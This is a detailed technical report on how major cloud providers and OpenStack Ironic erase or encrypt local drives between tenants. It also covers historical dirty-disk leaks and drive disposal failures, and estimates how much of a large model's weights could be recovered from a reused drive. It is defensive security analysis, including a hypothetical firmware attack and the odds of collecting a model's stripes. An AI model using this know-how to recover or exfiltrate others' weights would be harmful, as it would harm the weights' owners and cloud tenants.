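The table covers virtual machines and, for CoreWeave, the nodes of its managed Kubernetes service. The AWS column combines AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* and *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*. The Azure column follows Microsoft's *FAQ for Temp NVMe disks*, and the Oracle column follows Oracle's *Terminating an Instance* and *Cloud Compute FAQ*. Google Cloud and CoreWeave each describe their local drives in a single guide. CoreWeave last revised its guide on September 8, 2026. "Not stated" means the provider's description doesn't cover the point.

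| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Oracle Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Where the key is | A hardware module outside the drive | Not stated | Inside the drive | Not stated | The node's memory |
| Customer's own key | No | No | No; the platform manages it | Not stated | Not stated |
| What destroys the key or data | Stopping, hibernating or terminating the instance | Not stated | Deleting the virtual machine | Terminating the instance; method not stated | Rebooting the node |
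| After a reboot | Data stays | Data stays | Data may stay | Not stated | Data unreadable |
| After a stop | Data erased | Data lost, unless the customer chose to keep it | The customer gets blank disks | Data stays on most GPU machines | Not stated |
| After maintenance or migration | Data stays after a scheduled reboot, not after retirement | Data usually stays | Data lost, though it may stay if the hardware is the same | Not stated | Data unreadable if the node reboots |
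| After a host fault | Data stays after a power failure, not after automatic recovery | Google tries to recover the data for a set time | Data lost after automatic recovery | Not stated | Data unreadable if the node reboots |
| Promise about the next customer | No other instance can reach the data | Not stated | Nothing can read the data after deletion | Nobody can recover the data after termination | Not stated |

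### AWS keeps the key away from the drive

In an AWS server, the tenant's software runs on the main board, while separate computers called Nitro cards handle networking and storage. AWS designs the cards' chips and writes their firmware. When the tenant saves a weight file to a local NVMe drive, a Nitro card encrypts it with 256-bit AES before it reaches the drive, and the tenant can't turn this encryption off.

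The hardware generates a separate key for each volume. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the unencrypted key exists only in the card's protected memory, where neither AWS staff nor the tenant's software can reach it. AWS destroys the key when the instance stops, hibernates or terminates. Shutting down the operating system from inside the instance also destroys the key, because AWS treats it as a stop or a termination. The next tenant's volume has a new key, so if a fault let that tenant read the old flash pages, they would get only unintelligible data.

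It is less clear how AWS handles a power failure. The card's memory loses its contents without power, yet AWS says local data is still there when the instance reboots. So the hardware must keep something that lets it recover the key, presumably an encrypted copy in permanent storage. The main Nitro card has its own encrypted SSD, protected with the help of a security chip, but AWS doesn't say whether it stores volume keys there. If it does, destroying a key also requires destroying that stored copy or whatever decrypts it.

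AWS states in one document that it "resets" every block of the volume, and in another that it cryptographically erases every block. Only the second description identifies the method. According to Xebia, a technology consultancy, AWS removes the keys, leaves the encrypted data on the disks, and zeroes only the first and last bytes of a volume before its next use. Without the zeroing, the next operating system might interpret the leftover noise as a damaged file system.

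For volumes that support TRIM, AWS describes a fuller clean-up in *SSD instance store volumes for EC2 instances*. It says it trims the whole volume before allocating it to an instance. Xebia's account doesn't mention trimming and may describe different machines or an earlier practice. In both accounts the next tenant doesn't get the weights, but neither shows that the old data has been physically erased.

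A customer can also accidentally copy cached weights into a machine image. AWS lets customers save a machine as an image and start new instances from it. An older type of image, stored in AWS's S3 storage service, includes the contents of a Linux instance's local drives, and every instance launched from it starts with those contents. If the customer makes such an image while the weights are cached, destroying the volume's key later does not affect the copy in the image.

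### Azure relies on a key inside the drive

Microsoft says that all local NVMe disks on Azure virtual machines are encrypted by default. On v6 machines, which Azure began introducing in 2024, the storage device does the encrypting. It creates a media encryption key for each disk and never exposes the key to the server, the customer or Azure. When the customer deletes the virtual machine, the device destroys the key.

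On its v6-series and Lsv4-series machines, Azure also locks each drive with a PIN, as follows:

1. Azure generates a PIN for each media encryption key and stores it securely.
2. When the virtual machine starts, Azure sends the PIN to the drive.
3. The drive computes a second key from the PIN and uses it to unwrap the media encryption key. It never stores this second key.
4. When the virtual machine stops, the drive locks itself.

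A technician who removed the drive after the machine had stopped would need the PIN to read the weights. Azure's design avoids the password flaw that Meijer and van Gastel found in the Crucial MX100, if the drive's firmware implements the design. But Azure still relies on that firmware to destroy the key, whereas AWS can destroy its keys without involving the drive.

Azure's description is least clear about virtual machines that a customer has stopped but not deleted. When the machine starts again, its local disks are blank, so the customer has lost the weight cache. Microsoft says that stopping the machine locks the drive and that deleting the machine destroys the key. It doesn't say what happens to the key if another customer gets the old disk while the machine is stopped. Azure presumably creates a new key first, since the new customer couldn't use a locked disk, but Microsoft doesn't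 explicitly promise that the old key is destroyed in this case.

Microsoft also tells customers to expect to lose local data when Azure moves a machine or carries out maintenance, but says the disks may still be there if the hardware hasn't changed. This advice is useful for customers who want to keep their data, but it doesn't commit Azure to erasing anything.

### Google sometimes preserves local data on purpose

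Each of Google's eight-GPU A4 machines has 32 local disks of 375 GiB, which together could hold eight copies of Kimi K3. Google encrypts everything customers write to these disks and doesn't let them supply their own keys.

Google does more than the other providers to keep local data available. The data survives both a reboot of the tenant's operating system and live migration, in which Google moves a running virtual machine to another host before maintenance. Some machines, including most with GPUs, can't migrate live, so Google restarts them in place with their data intact. Through a preview feature, customers can also ask Google to keep local disk data while a machine is stopped or suspended.

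Live migration must create a second copy of the data on the new host. Google doesn't say when it erases the first copy or destroys its key. Any weights on the disks could remain in the old host's flash after the customer's machine has moved.

After a host fault, if the customer has turned on automatic restart, Google tries to recover the local disks for a period that the customer can set, even to zero. If it succeeds, the machine restarts with its weight cache. If time runs out first, the machine restarts with blank disks, and Google calls the original data unrecoverable. During the attempt, though, Google must still have both the encrypted data and a working key, and the attempt could fail simply because the host was too badly damaged to repair in time. "Unrecoverable" may therefore mean only that the customer cannot get the data back.

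Google Cloud explained in May 2024 that its computing products mark deleted data as available space and overwrite it over time. Deletion from active systems generally takes about two months, and the company commits to finishing within about 180 days, including backups. For Cloud Storage, which holds files separately from any server, Google says it also destroys encryption keys. It doesn't say the same of computing products or mention local SSDs by name, so this general account doesn't settle what happens to those disks between customers.

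Google is unlikely to leave a usable key in place when it gives a disk to a new customer. The new machine probably gets a new key or a disk that returns zeros, and either would prevent the next tenant from reading the old weights. But Google doesn't state this in its published description, so the owner of the weights has to infer it.

### Oracle promises a result but not a method

Oracle says that terminating an instance "securely erases the NVMe drives" and that nobody can recover the data afterward. Oracle makes a stronger promise than Google but gives less detail about how the erasure works. It could be overwriting the drives, running a block erase or destroying a key. These methods leave different things in the flash, as explained earlier, so a customer who needs a NIST purge would have to ask which one Oracle uses.

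The two Oracle documents also differ slightly in scope. The instructions for terminating an instance apply to any instance with NVMe storage. In the FAQ, Oracle promises secure wiping for "storage-optimized instances", which are a separate product from GPU machines. The broader wording is probably correct, but a company that rents GPU machines should confirm this with Oracle.

Stopping an Oracle GPU machine usually doesn't erase anything. Oracle holds the GPUs and local drives for the customer and, for most types of GPU machine, keeps charging for them. Stopping an AWS machine destroys the encryption key for the local drives, so a company that shuts down idle servers would lose its cached data on AWS but usually keep it on Oracle.

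### CoreWeave's key disappears at every reboot

CoreWeave combines a node's local NVMe drives into one encrypted array mounted at /mnt/local. The encryption key exists only in the node's memory, so a reboot, crash or maintenance restart discards it and makes everything on the array unreadable. The customer doesn't have to request this.

Most of CoreWeave's GPU nodes have eight drives in a RAID 10 array. The drives form four pairs of identical copies, and the array spreads each large file across the pairs. A 1,561 GB cache of Kimi K3 would occupy 3,122 GB, or about 390 GB on each drive. A thief would need at least one drive from every pair to collect the whole model. Some GPU nodes have only two drives, which mirror each other, so each would hold a complete copy. In either case the drives contain only encrypted data, so a thief would also need the key from the running node.

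This arrangement depends on a reboot rather than on the drive erasing anything. CoreWeave's storage guide includes no commitment to reboot a node between customers. A reboot is very likely, since a provider would normally reinstall or test the node, but the owner of the weights has to assume it happens unless CoreWeave commits to it in writing.

### Nodes that keep running

All of these safeguards are triggered by events that affect a whole machine, such as a stop, a deletion or a reboot. Kubernetes can delete a pod and start another without any of these events. While the node is running, files are decrypted automatically for any program with permission to read their directory.

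Files in a hostPath directory remain after the pod that wrote them is removed, and CoreWeave warns customers that they must clean up these directories themselves. It recommends emptyDir for most temporary data. On CoreWeave's nodes, both kinds of directory are normally on the same encrypted array.

Suppose a company rents a node for a year and uses it to run models for its clients. It caches client A's private model in a hostPath directory. After 30 days client A leaves, and the company deletes the pod but forgets the files. Client B's pod starts on the same node the next day. The node doesn't reboot until day 90, so client A's complete weights stay on it for about 60 days after client A leaves, and client B can read them if its pod can mount the directory. The cloud provider has no reason to wipe anything, because its customer, the company, is still renting the node.

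This matters most to client A, who has a contract with the company in the middle and may not know which cloud that company uses. It also matters to the company, because an intruder who breaks out of client B's pod could steal client A's model too.

Rebooting between clients would clear local data at CoreWeave but not at AWS or Google. If the company moved its clusters from CoreWeave to AWS and still only rebooted them between clients, any cache it forgot to delete would stay readable. On AWS it would have to delete the files or, better, replace the instance, which destroys the encryption key.

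If the next pod has administrator rights over the node, it may be able to read the deleted files until the drive processes a Deallocate command. On an encrypted disk, Linux's usual disk-encryption software blocks that command unless an administrator allows it through.

### The "dirty disks" of 2011 and 2012

Some cloud providers have left one customer's data on disks where the next customer could read it. The best-known case comes from *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011), for which the British consultancy Context Information Security tested virtual servers at four providers. At two of them, the testers could read data that other customers had left on the disks. None of the four encrypted disks by default. All four passed a similar test for data left in memory.

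Context withheld the providers' names while they worked on fixes. Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws* later listed Amazon EC2, Gigenet and Rackspace among the four. Technology Decisions' *Dirty disks raise new questions about cloud security* reported in April 2012 that the two that failed were Rackspace and VPS.NET.

A tester rented a new Linux server and used a standard program to look for readable text in a part of the raw disk that should have been empty. The text it found mentioned WordPress and a MySQL database, neither of which the tester had installed. These could have been leftovers in the provider's own template, so the tester rented a second server to check. Its disk held completely different data, including fragments of a website's customer database and logs that identified the server they came from. Elsewhere the testers found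 files of password hashes. The newest data was less than a week old.

An attacker couldn't choose a victim this way, because the fragments came from whoever had used that part of the disk before. Some new servers had no old data, even at the providers with the flaw.

The fault lay in how the providers created virtual disks. They set aside a stretch of physical disk and copied an operating system to the start of it without erasing the rest. Rackspace's older platform let virtual machines read the physical disk directly, so they could read any old data left there. Rackspace did overwrite disk space with zeros when a customer deleted a server, but this sometimes failed. It had decided against wiping the space again for each new customer because that would have made new servers slow to start.

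The repair took Rackspace about a year. It first had to make sure that every operation that freed disk space, including migrations and backups, also wiped it. Thousands of running servers already had fragments of other customers' data on their disks, so Rackspace cleaned those disks or moved the servers to a newer platform, where a tenant can't read a block before writing to it. In a statement quoted in Computerwoche's *Some cloud providers have "dirty disks"*, Rackspace said it now wiped all data effectively whenever disk space was reassigned. The testers checked again and found no old data.

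VPS.NET said it had installed a fix within 15 days but gave no details. It used a commercial package called OnApp, as did more than 250 other providers. OnApp's developer responded by offering a secure wipe that customers had to select when they deleted a server, because wiping every disk would have put too much load on the hardware.

### DigitalOcean's unscrubbed SSDs

DigitalOcean, which now also rents out GPU servers, faced the same trade-off between speed and wiping. It securely erased old data until it introduced SSD-based plans. On April 2, 2013, after a reporter from *Wired* called about leftover data, DigitalOcean announced that every new virtual server would have a blank disk. It said that fewer than 3 percent of its servers were at risk and that the problem was solved.

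Before the year ended, the company stopped wiping disks by default because, as it grew, wiping slowed its systems down and made some deletions take a long time. Wiping became an option called "scrubbing", and the company didn't email news of the change to customers who deleted servers through its programming interface (API).

VentureBeat reported that in late December the researcher Jeffrey Paul created a new server and recovered another customer's web logs from the previous day. According to eWEEK, the problem affected only customers who deleted servers through the API. Many of them didn't write the API commands themselves. Apache Libcloud, an open-source library for controlling many clouds, never sent the option that requested a scrub, so its users unknowingly left their data behind. INCIBE's *CVE-2013-6480* (2014), a public vulnerability entry for the flaw, covers Libcloud versions 0.12.3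 to 0.13.2 and rates the severity as low, which would be far too low for a customer with valuable weights on the disk.

On December 29, DigitalOcean maintained that no data had leaked between accounts, because customers could have chosen to scrub their disks. Two days later it called the change a mistake and said it would scrub the disk at every deletion, however the customer requested the deletion. It also rebuilt its virtual disks so that any block returns zeros until the new tenant writes to it.

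The second repair protects the next tenant even if a scrub fails, but it hides old data without erasing it. Scrubbing overwrote data with zeros, so neither repair ruled out recovery in a laboratory.

A cloud provider may also keep a snapshot of a deleted server. In a 2014 discussion thread, *DigitalOcean not destroying droplets securely, data is completely recoverable*, DigitalOcean's cofounder Moisey Uretsky explained that the company kept a snapshot of each deleted server for 24 hours. The snapshots had let 752 customers recover 1,154 deleted servers. Only the original customer could restore a snapshot, so this wasn't a leak between tenants, but a customer who had asked for a scrub could reasonably have believed that no copy was left. Uretsky said that the company would no longer make a snapshot when a customer asked for a permanent scrub.

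These failures would be harder to repeat on a drive that encrypts each tenant's data with a separate key. In 2012 and 2013, a provider that skipped the wipe exposed readable files. If AWS skipped every other step but changed the key, the next tenant would see only unreadable data. The key change itself could still fail, or a provider could choose to keep data longer than the customer expects.

### Who has checked the providers' claims?

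AWS has published the most evidence from outside the company. In late 2022 it hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the Nitro design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review focused on AWS's claims about its administrative APIs, the commands staff use to manage the servers. According to NCC Group's summary, the review also covered how AWS develops and deploys the software behind those APIs.

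*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven AWS claims that reviewers examined and reports that they found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims. Liguori, who wrote it, is an AWS vice president, so this is the company's own summary. One of the claims is that AWS employees have no mechanism for accessing customers' content on local instance storage. This matters because insiders with such access could copy the weights while the key still existed.

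The seven claims don't include AWS destroying the keys when an instance stops. The reviewers also examined the design and did not test whether a particular server's drive held readable data afterward. AWS paid for the review, which is normal but gave it a say in what the reviewers examined. In slides, AWS (2026) repeats that nobody can access customers' data on encrypted local storage and says that its service terms include these restrictions, so a customer could treat a breach of them as a breach of contract.

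The table's claims about Google, Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave come from the companies' own documentation. These companies are also audited for security certificates, but a certificate doesn't show when a given drive's key was destroyed. The documentation is still some evidence, because a large provider has a lot to lose if customers catch it making a false statement about erasure. It is weakest where the wording is vague, as with Oracle's "securely erases".

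Outside researchers have done little on local disks since 2013. A much larger study of cloud reuse came from Penn State in 2022. Over 101 days, the researchers rented more than 3 million servers, which received 1.5 million different internet addresses. They collected data that other people's systems were still sending to the addresses' previous holders, including financial transactions and GPS locations. The study is good evidence that cloud handovers can leak data on a large scale, but the data leaked through reused addresses, not disks.

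No one appears to have published a disk study of that size, or a case since 2013 in which a tenant of one of these five providers read another tenant's local files. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring, since anyone who rents a server can look for leftover data. The closest thing to a direct outside check of a provider's wipe is still the 2012 retest of Rackspace, which was clean. Such a result holds only until the provider changes its settings, as DigitalOcean did within nine months of announcing its fix.

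## What happens to rented whole servers, failed drives and retired hardware?

Customers who rent a whole server control its drives directly, and the provider has to wipe those drives afterwards. Some software for this job erases only the partition tables by default. A failed drive may not accept an erase command, so large cloud providers destroy such drives on site. The best-documented wiping failure happened after equipment had left the data centre, when a bank paid for a wipe that nobody carried out.

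### Why bare metal is harder to reclaim

Carne, who co-wrote an account of Oracle's bare-metal server design for the company, says that only the customer's code runs on the machine. There is therefore no hypervisor, and the customer has direct access to the drives. A careful customer can erase them before leaving, but a customer could also lock a drive, write-protect it or replace its firmware. The provider gets the server back in an unknown state and can't trust any software still on it.

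Altered drive firmware is the most serious of these problems, because the firmware both erases the drive and reports whether the erase worked. A malicious tenant could install firmware that falsely reports successful erases, give up the server, wait for someone else to cache a model on it, and then rent it again to collect the weights. Nobody appears to have reported such an attack on a cloud provider, and the attacker would need to get the same machine back.

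### How Ironic cleans a server

Ironic manages bare-metal servers for OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud software. Anyone can read how it prepares a server for the next customer, which is rarely true of the large providers' own systems. With the default settings in OpenStack's *Node cleaning*, a server goes through these steps:

1. The customer gives up the server, and Ironic moves it from the "active" state to "cleaning".
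2. The server starts a small operating system that runs from memory, so the old tenant's software isn't running.
3. Ironic erases the metadata on each drive, such as the partition table. This prevents the server from starting the old workload again.
4. Ironic erases the whole of each drive.
5. If every step succeeds, the server becomes available to the next customer. If one fails, the server goes into a "clean failed" state.

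Operators can switch the third and fourth steps off separately, and a third method, called express, is available as a compromise.

| Method | What it does to an NVMe drive | On by default | What the next tenant could read if only this method ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata erase | Removes the records that describe the drive's layout | Yes | Most of an unencrypted weight cache |
| Full erase | Uses the drive's own secure erase | Yes | Nothing, if the command works |
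| Express erase | Uses the drive's own secure erase if there is one, and otherwise erases only metadata | No | Nothing, or most of the cache, depending on the drive |

OpenStack notes that recovering data after a metadata erase would take expertise and specialized tools. This requirement is a rather weak obstacle here, because a bare-metal tenant can read the raw drive, and in 2011 testers used a standard program to find other customers' data on cloud disks.

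For the full erase, Ironic sends an NVMe drive the Format NVM command, not Sanitize. It uses cryptographic erase if the drive supports it and User Data Erase if it doesn't, according to OpenDev, which hosts the source code. One drive in a server might therefore still hold encrypted weights with no key, while another has had its flash erased. Jetico lists User Data Erase only as a clear technique, so an operator who has promised a purge should check which setting Ironic used on each drive.

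If the secure erase fails, Ironic normally stops and keeps the server out of use. An older version of the settings file on OpenDev shows this as the default, along with an option to overwrite the drive and carry on. The overwrite consists of one pass of random data and one of zeros, and Ironic handles one drive at a time unless the operator changes that too. For a server with eight 3.84 TB drives that each accept 2 GB per second, this would take:

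8 drives × 2 passes × 32 minutes = 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours

Stopping is also the safer response to a drive that the last tenant has locked or write-protected. The provider loses the use of the server for a while, but the next tenant doesn't receive an unwiped drive.

### Defaults in the software around Ironic

Operators often install or control Ironic through other software, which can have weaker defaults:

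- Bifrost, a tool that installs Ironic on its own, erases only metadata by default. According to OpenDev's *Enable metadata cleaning by default*, a long wipe might surprise new users whose test server becomes unavailable.
- TripleO, an older OpenStack installer, left automated cleaning off altogether, although OpenStack strongly recommended erasing at least the metadata.
- OpenShift is Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, and it can manage physical servers through Ironic. An unresolved feature request, Red Hat's *Expose full secure disk cleaning in BareMetalHost API*, describes only two cleaning modes for them, "disabled" and "metadata", with "metadata" as the default. The request is for a full erase, for customers who care about security.

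These defaults are reasonable for a test machine or a cluster that one team uses, but unsafe for a company that passes servers between customers. Since the 2025.2 release, operators can also replace Ironic's automatic steps with a runbook, a list of steps they write themselves. OpenStack warns that Ironic doesn't check whether the runbook erases the disks. If the operator allows it, a server's owner can assign a runbook that does nothing.

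A tenant whose provider uses Ironic therefore still needs to know whether the provider runs the full erase on every server between customers, and what happens to a server when the erase fails.

### The changed bit on IBM's cloud

In February 2019, the security company Eclypsium published the result of a test of whether a firmware change made by one bare-metal customer would still be there for the next. The researchers didn't look for old data on the server's drives.

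The researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, which IBM had bought and made part of its cloud. Like most servers, it had a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the machine remotely. The researchers recorded the server's serial numbers. They then flipped one bit in a comment in a text file on the controller, a harmless change that was easy to recognize, and created an extra administrator account there. Then they gave up the server and rented others from the same data centre, which seemed to have few machines of that type, until they received the same one under a different user account.

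IBM's reclaiming process had removed the extra account but left the flipped bit in place. The controller had also kept its old logs and root password. A real attacker could have installed malicious firmware instead of changing a comment.

IBM rated the problem low severity. Eclypsium disagreed and scored it 9.3 out of 10, pointing out that the controller can access the server's files and memory and send data over a network. IBM said it was reinstalling the firmware, but Tech Monitor wrote that Eclypsium still had unauthorized access on the morning of February 26.

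This case shows that a reclaiming process can clean one kind of stored state and miss another on the same component. It involved one server at one provider, and it doesn't show that IBM left anyone's files behind. Malicious firmware from an earlier tenant could also steal the next tenant's model weights while they are in use, and wiping the drives afterward wouldn't prevent that.

### Oracle's firmware reset

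To deal with this problem, Oracle builds a root of trust into each of its cloud servers, a separate piece of hardware that tenants can't reach. Carne says the root of trust starts before the rest of the server and uses electrical signals to erase the management controller's storage, without using the firmware already there. It then installs a known good copy of that firmware. The clean controller does the same for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. Once the processor is running, Oracle reinstalls the firmware of the other components, including the network cards, GPUs and NVMe drives.

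The order matters because each component gets its new firmware from one that Oracle has already cleaned. If any part of the wipe fails or reports an error, Oracle's security team investigates and no customer gets the server in the meantime. Oracle lets customers change firmware, rather than blocking all changes, because they asked for that freedom, partly so that they could configure the drives' encryption themselves.

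Oracle's *Secure Compute* promises the firmware reset for every type of instance, so it also covers servers that run virtual machines. New firmware doesn't remove old files such as model weights, but it makes a drive more likely to carry out an erase command properly. Carne adds that Oracle erases local volumes using methods recommended by NIST, which could mean either a clear or a purge. These claims all come from Oracle, although its engineers checked some of the erase signals with a logic analyzer, which records electrical signals between chips.

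### When a drive fails

Some worn-out SSDs switch to a read-only mode to protect their data. The server can still read every file on such a drive, but an erase may fail.

By default, Ironic's full erase fails if it finds a read-only drive. Kreger (2020), in *Add knob for read-only and "erase_devices"*, explains that erasing only metadata would leave sensitive information on the drive, and adds an option to skip read-only drives if the operator considers this acceptable. Skipping a drive may be acceptable if it never holds customers' data. But if a worn-out cache drive has become read-only, skipping it could let the next tenant read a complete set of old weights, with file names.

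In other cases the drive's controller chip fails and the drive stops responding. If the drive encrypted its data, a laboratory can't read the data from the flash chips alone. But if the drive also holds its own key, someone who repairs it may be able to read everything. AWS and CoreWeave prevent this by keeping the key outside the drive.

Drives fail often enough that a provider needs a routine for handling them. A cluster of 1,000 nodes with eight drives each has 8,000 drives. If 1 percent of them fail each year, technicians remove 80 drives a year, or about three every two weeks. The owner of a failed drive usually has three choices.

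| Choice | Who handles the drive | How the weights could leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return it under warranty | Carriers, the manufacturer and perhaps a repair firm | Someone repairs the drive or reads its chips | Little, since the manufacturer replaces the drive |
| Keep it | The owner's staff | Someone loses or steals it from storage | A new drive, or an extra fee in the support contract |
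| Destroy it on site | Data-centre staff | The drive never reaches the shredder, or a chip survives | A new drive, unless the manufacturer accepts proof of destruction |

Returning the drive is cheapest but gives the least protection. The manufacturer may want to find out why the drive failed, and with its diagnostic tools and knowledge of the firmware, it can probably read more of the drive than most outsiders could. It may also repair the drive and send it to another customer. Even if the contract protects the data well enough to satisfy NIST's draft, other people have the weights for weeks.

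Some server makers let customers keep failed drives for an extra fee. No carrier or repair firm then handles the drives, but keeping them doesn't erase their data, so the customer still needs to destroy them soon.

Large cloud providers generally destroy failed drives on site. According to Carne, Oracle mechanically destroys drives inside the data centre, tracks each one with a ticket and reviews the process. A Microsoft employee, replying to Mayur's question *How does Azure delete the data* (2021), wrote that Microsoft staff destroy failed and retired drives on site and track them until the end. The tenant whose weights are on the drive normally has no say in this and may never learn that the drive failed.

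### Why cloud companies shred working drives

Many retired drives still work, so providers could erase and resell them. Large cloud companies shred them by default because they don't trust the drives' own cryptographic erase. The OCP specification for L.O.C.K. cites Meijer and van Gastel's study as a reason for this distrust.

The policy creates a lot of waste. A provider that retires 10,000 nodes with eight drives each shreds 80,000 drives, including many that never held anything secret. Nobody can reuse the drives or their components, and manufacturers have to make new drives for buyers who would have accepted used ones.

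For the provider itself, the loss is smaller than the price of a new drive, because a retired drive is worth only what a second-hand buyer would pay. Destroying it makes financial sense if:

*p* × *L* > *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone recovers and misuses the data after a wipe, *L* is the resulting loss, and *V* is the drive's resale value. Suppose the drive would sell for $300. If it held a complete closed model and a leak would cost the owner $100 million, destroying it is worthwhile even if *p* is only three in a million. If the worst possible loss is $10,000, *p* would have to be above 3 percent.

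No one has good enough data on current NVMe drives to show that *p* is below three in a million, so the providers' caution looks justified for a drive that held a valuable closed model. The same caution wastes a drive if it held only Kimi K3's public weights. But the provider usually doesn't know what its tenants stored, and a leak would mostly harm the tenants, so it is simplest to treat every drive as if it held something valuable.

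Destroying a drive gives more assurance if the provider wipes it first. If one wipe in 100 fails and one drive in 100 is never shredded, both steps fail for only one drive in 10,000, as long as the two failures are unrelated. Sometimes they are related. A dead drive can't be wiped, so only shredding protects its data, and a dishonest contractor may skip both steps.

### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

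In 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. A 2022 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*, describes what happened to the equipment. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The bank hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to remove about 4,900 devices, including 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. A specialist firm was supposed to wipe the drives and resell them. At first it did, and it recorded its work in a database that the bank could see, but nobody at the bank looked at it. Early in the project the moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling the drives to another firm, which believed they were already blank.

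The second firm issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk. The moving company passed these on to the bank as certificates of destruction. The bank didn't review them and kept paying for wiping that no longer took place.

In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank to say that he had bought some of its hard drives from an online auction site and could read its data. In June 2021 the bank got back another 14 drives from a later buyer. Thirteen of these together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing.

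The arrays split each file across several drives, much as RAID 0 does with a weight cache. This should have given some protection, because anyone trying to read the files would need most of an array's drives, in the right order. So the bank's rules called for secure transport or for moving an array's drives separately. But the drives travelled in their original shelves, and the second firm sold shelves with the drives still inside. A company that sells a retired AI server with all its drives in place would likewise give the buyer every slice of the model.

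A second failure at the bank involved devices that were even more like a weight cache. They stored fragments of recently used documents at branch offices so that staff could open the documents faster. The devices could encrypt their data, but the bank didn't turn encryption on until 2018, and a software flaw then limited it to new or overwritten data. The bank later found that 42 of the devices were missing, and all of them might have held unencrypted customer data.

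The bank paid several times for these failures:

| Year | Who acted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The bank regulator OCC (2020), over the two data centres | $60 million |
| 2022 | Customers, in a lawsuit reported by S&P Global | $60 million |
| 2022 | The SEC | $35 million |
| 2023 | Six states, according to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Attorney General Clark and Commissioner Gaffney Announce $595,000 Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023) | $6.5 million |

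The total is $161.5 million. Regulators probably wouldn't react the same way to leaked weights, because the SEC's case rested on rules that protect customers' personal information. Weights that contain no personal data would fall outside those rules, so the model's owner would probably have to rely on its contract with whoever lost the drive.

The case applies well to AI servers in one respect, because people didn't wipe the drives and nobody checked, which can happen with any kind of drive. Encryption with a key held outside the drives would have protected the data even if every later step had gone wrong.

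Better records would have helped too, although records can also cause confusion. For another project, the moving company certified the destruction of 244 drives from 61 servers, but the serial numbers didn't match the bank's list. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the bank and the moving company had recorded different ones. Because the drives no longer existed, the bank had to ask the manufacturers which numbers belonged to the same drive.

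### Second-hand drives and recycled chips

Researchers have bought used storage to see how often sellers leave data on it. According to Schneider and colleagues, Garfinkel and Shelat did this in 2003 with 83 second-hand hard disks and found recoverable data on 49, including credit-card numbers and medical records.

In their own study, Schneider and colleagues found old data on 75 of 614 cheap USB drives sold as new. They think two of the 75 held only pictures from the seller's tests, which leaves 73 with signs of recycled chips. Files on the drives suggested that the chips had previously been used in smart TVs, Android devices, printers and voice recorders. One drive held more than 10,000 images, most of them private. The affected drives came mainly from a few suppliers, so the overall rate of 12 percent depends heavily on which suppliers the researchers chose.

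| Sample | Devices with data | Rate | How well the rate carries over to data-centre NVMe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 second-hand hard disks, bought in 2003 | 49 | 59% | Poorly: the disks were magnetic, old and mostly from before drives encrypted data by default |
| 14 of Morgan Stanley's drives, recovered in 2021 | 13 | 93% | Not at all as a rate: they came from equipment that the contractor had sold without wiping |
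| 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, mostly bought in 2018 | 75 | 12% | Poorly: the chips came from consumer devices, and the researchers chose the cheapest products |

Old data is also easier to read from the recycled chips than from those in a server's SSD. Most USB drives use memory chips with a built-in controller, so when someone reuses such a chip in a new product, the old controller and its map of the data may go with it. In an NVMe drive the controller is usually a separate chip, so flash taken from a scrapped drive would hold scattered pages, often encrypted, without the map needed to put them in order.

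However, these studies could easily have missed model weights. Schneider and colleagues searched mainly with file-carving programs, which look for patterns that mark familiar file types, such as photographs and documents. They discarded anything that looked random, as fragments of a weight file usually do, so they would probably have counted a drive full of such fragments as empty.

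## How much of a model could someone recover from a reused or retired drive?

Someone could recover a complete model from an unencrypted drive if the node kept the whole cache on that drive or on a mirrored pair. One drive from a larger array holds only a fraction of the model, which is probably too little to run but enough to reveal much about the model's design. If the drive is encrypted and every copy of the key is gone, they could recover nothing useful.

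### One trillion parameters on eight drives

A closed model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. Suppose a node caches it without encryption on eight drives in RAID 10, the layout that CoreWeave uses (with encryption) on most of its GPU nodes. Each of the array's four mirrored pairs holds a quarter of the data:

1 TB ÷ 4 = 250 GB per drive

The array splits files into chunks and writes them to the pairs in turn. Linux's software RAID uses 512 KiB chunks by default, so one drive would hold about 477,000 of them. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix fills 128 chunks of 64 rows each. The drive would have 64 rows, then a gap of 192, then another 64, and so on. It would therefore hold a quarter of every large matrix, but no complete one.

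| Layout | What one drive holds | Drives needed for everything |
|---|---|---|
| One drive | 1 TB | One |
| Two mirrored drives | 1 TB | One |
| Eight drives in RAID 10 | 250 GB | Four, one from each pair |
| Eight drives in RAID 0 | 125 GB | Eight |
| Four nodes, each caching a quarter of the model on eight drives in RAID 10 | 62.5 GB | Sixteen, four from each node |
| A 2 GB adapter on eight drives in RAID 10 | 0.5 GB | Four, one from each pair |

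Someone who picks four of the eight RAID 10 drives at random has a 23 percent chance of getting one from each mirrored pair (16 of 70 possible selections). With six drives, the chance of getting at least one from each pair is 86 percent.

The four-node row applies only if the operator sets up each node to cache just its own share of the model, which Hyperstack did not do in its deployment of Kimi K3.

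An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without altering its original weights. It is useless without the original model, but if that model is public, the adapter is the only secret part. The 2 GB adapter in the table would have one billion parameters at two bytes each. An adapter this small could in principle survive entirely in the spare flash that an overwrite misses.

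### Putting the fragments in order

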